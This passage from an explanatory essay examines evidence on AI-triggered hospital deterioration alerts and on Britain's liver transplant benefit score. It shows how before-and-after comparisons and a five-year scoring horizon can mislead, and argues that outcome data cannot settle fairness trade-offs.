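Hospital wards have a similar problem with delay. Patients often show signs of decline hours before a crisis, but a nurse has to notice the signs and decide to call for help. Many American hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, a program that scores each patient's risk from vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' observations. Nahass and colleagues studied a system in 11 hospitals that also automatically called the rapid response team, a group of critical care staff.

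After AI-triggered rapid response notifications were introduced, mortality among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, or about one fewer death for every 22 patients. The rapid response teams also went out more often. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, rates the evidence as good and describes the result as an association.

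A fall in deaths this large among so many patients is unlikely to be due to chance. But a before-and-after comparison can't show that the hospitals' new system caused it, because they may also have hired more nurses or treated infections better over the same period.

An Australian trial published in 2005 shows how comparing outcomes before and after a change can mislead. Ken Hillman and colleagues randomly assigned 23 hospitals either to introduce emergency teams for deteriorating patients or to carry on as before. Unexpected deaths fell across the hospitals as a whole during the study, but the hospitals with the new teams did not do clearly better than the others. If researchers had studied only the hospitals with new teams, they could have credited the teams with an improvement that was happening anyway.

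The death rate among high-risk patients can also fall because different patients are counted as high-risk. Suppose that before the alerts, 23 of 100 high-risk patients die. Afterwards, nurses measure vital signs more often, so the program also flags 30 milder cases that it would previously have missed, one of whom dies. If 23 of the original 100 still die, the rate is now 24 of 130, or 18.5%. It has fallen by almost as much as in the 11 hospitals, without any lives being saved. Nothing suggests that this happened in Nahass and colleagues' study, but two percentages alone cannot rule it out.

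Better evidence comes from hospitals that start using alerts at different times, because researchers can compare those that have them with those still waiting. Gabriel Escobar and colleagues did this at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian hospital group, and reported in 2020 that patients who reached the alert threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days when the system was running. This result makes it more plausible that the alerts in the 11 hospitals saved lives, though the two systems differ in how much they leave to people. At Kaiser Permanente, nurses working remotely checked the alerts before passing them on.

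Even if the alerts saved lives, the program's own judgement may not have improved. It could have scored every patient as before, with lives saved because the hospitals stopped waiting for someone to act on the score. The new arrangement does rank patients, because a team at one bedside cannot be at another. If a nurse is worried about a patient whom the program scores as low-risk, that patient might now wait longer. Any resulting death would not appear among the 23,132, so the hospitals would have to count deaths among all their patients to detect this harm.

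### Britain's formula for offering livers

In liver transplantation, helping one patient nearly always means passing over another. Before 2018, British hospitals received most livers from donors in their own region and chose among their own patients. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation, has offered most livers from brain-dead donors through a national list. A program calculates a transplant benefit score for each patient when a liver becomes available, using 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor:

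score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

Both terms cover only the next five years. The patient with the highest score usually gets the first offer, although the most urgent cases, such as sudden liver failure, have separate priority.

A modelling study published in 2024 by Attia and colleagues found that this formula favours older patients over younger ones. In 2023, Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score highly enough to get priority, however ill they were. Arvind Narayanan and colleagues traced much of the problem to the five-year limit. Most people who receive a liver survive for most of the following five years, whatever their age, so the ranking depends largely on how long patients are expected to live without a transplant. Older patients score higher because they tend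 to have a worse outlook without one.

Two invented patients show what the limit does.

| Patient | Years lived out of five without a transplant | Years lived out of five with one | Benefit score | Years gained over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 13 |
| Aged 30 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 28 |

The older patient gets the liver because the score leaves out everything after the fifth year. If it counted whole lifetimes, the younger patient would rank well ahead. Nobody wrote a rule to put older patients first, and someone reading the formula might not notice that it could have this effect.

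Elisa Allen and colleagues, who helped to develop the scheme, reported in 2024 that in its first two years fewer patients died on the waiting list, and patients lived longer after joining it. The scheme is designed to prevent deaths on the list, so it favours people who would otherwise die soon, many of whom are older. Younger patients also have another route to a transplant, because surgeons choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. Predictions beyond five years are less reliable because they depend on data from patients who had their transplants long ago, when treatment was different.

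These are serious arguments, although the evidence on deaths is again a before-and-after comparison. None of them shows that five years is the right period. Researchers who judge the scheme by waiting-list deaths and five-year survival will find that it works well, because the formula is designed to improve nearly the same outcomes. If ignoring later years is a mistake, they could collect such data for decades without discovering it.

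Counting whole lifetimes would disadvantage older patients, and people whose poverty or other illnesses shorten their lives, by pushing them down the list. Respondents to Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey favoured the young, so many would probably accept the effect on older patients, but fewer might accept the effect on the other group.

In 2021 NHS Blood and Transplant adjusted the scheme by starting a pilot that gave separate priority to patients whose long-term liver disease had suddenly caused other organs to fail, because they were likely to die within weeks. The pilot helped a group that the score had served badly, but it did not address the complaint about age. The formula still included the five-year limit when Attia and colleagues and Narayanan and colleagues criticized it in 2024.

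### What counting can settle

MADIT-RIT gave doctors an easy choice because, with the high-rate setting, about 80 fewer patients received needless treatment and fewer patients died. Suppose the setting had instead spared 80 patients needless treatment but caused one extra death. Doctors would have learned both effects from the trial, but they would still have had to decide, with their patients, whether to accept the extra death in exchange for less needless treatment.

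Outcome feedback can therefore correct a machine's ranking when people agree on what they want but are wrong about how to get it. It can also reveal a trade-off that nobody knew they were making, if someone counts the people affected on both sides. It misses risks that happen to hurt nobody. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without hurting anyone, so people had to object to the risk itself.

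When a change benefits some people and harms others, more data cannot settle whether it is fair. NHS Blood and Transplant could rerun its simulations with a ten-year limit to estimate how many extra deaths on the waiting list the limit would cause and how many years of life it would add. It could then publish both figures by age group and ask patients, including those who would lose priority, whether the trade-off was fair.
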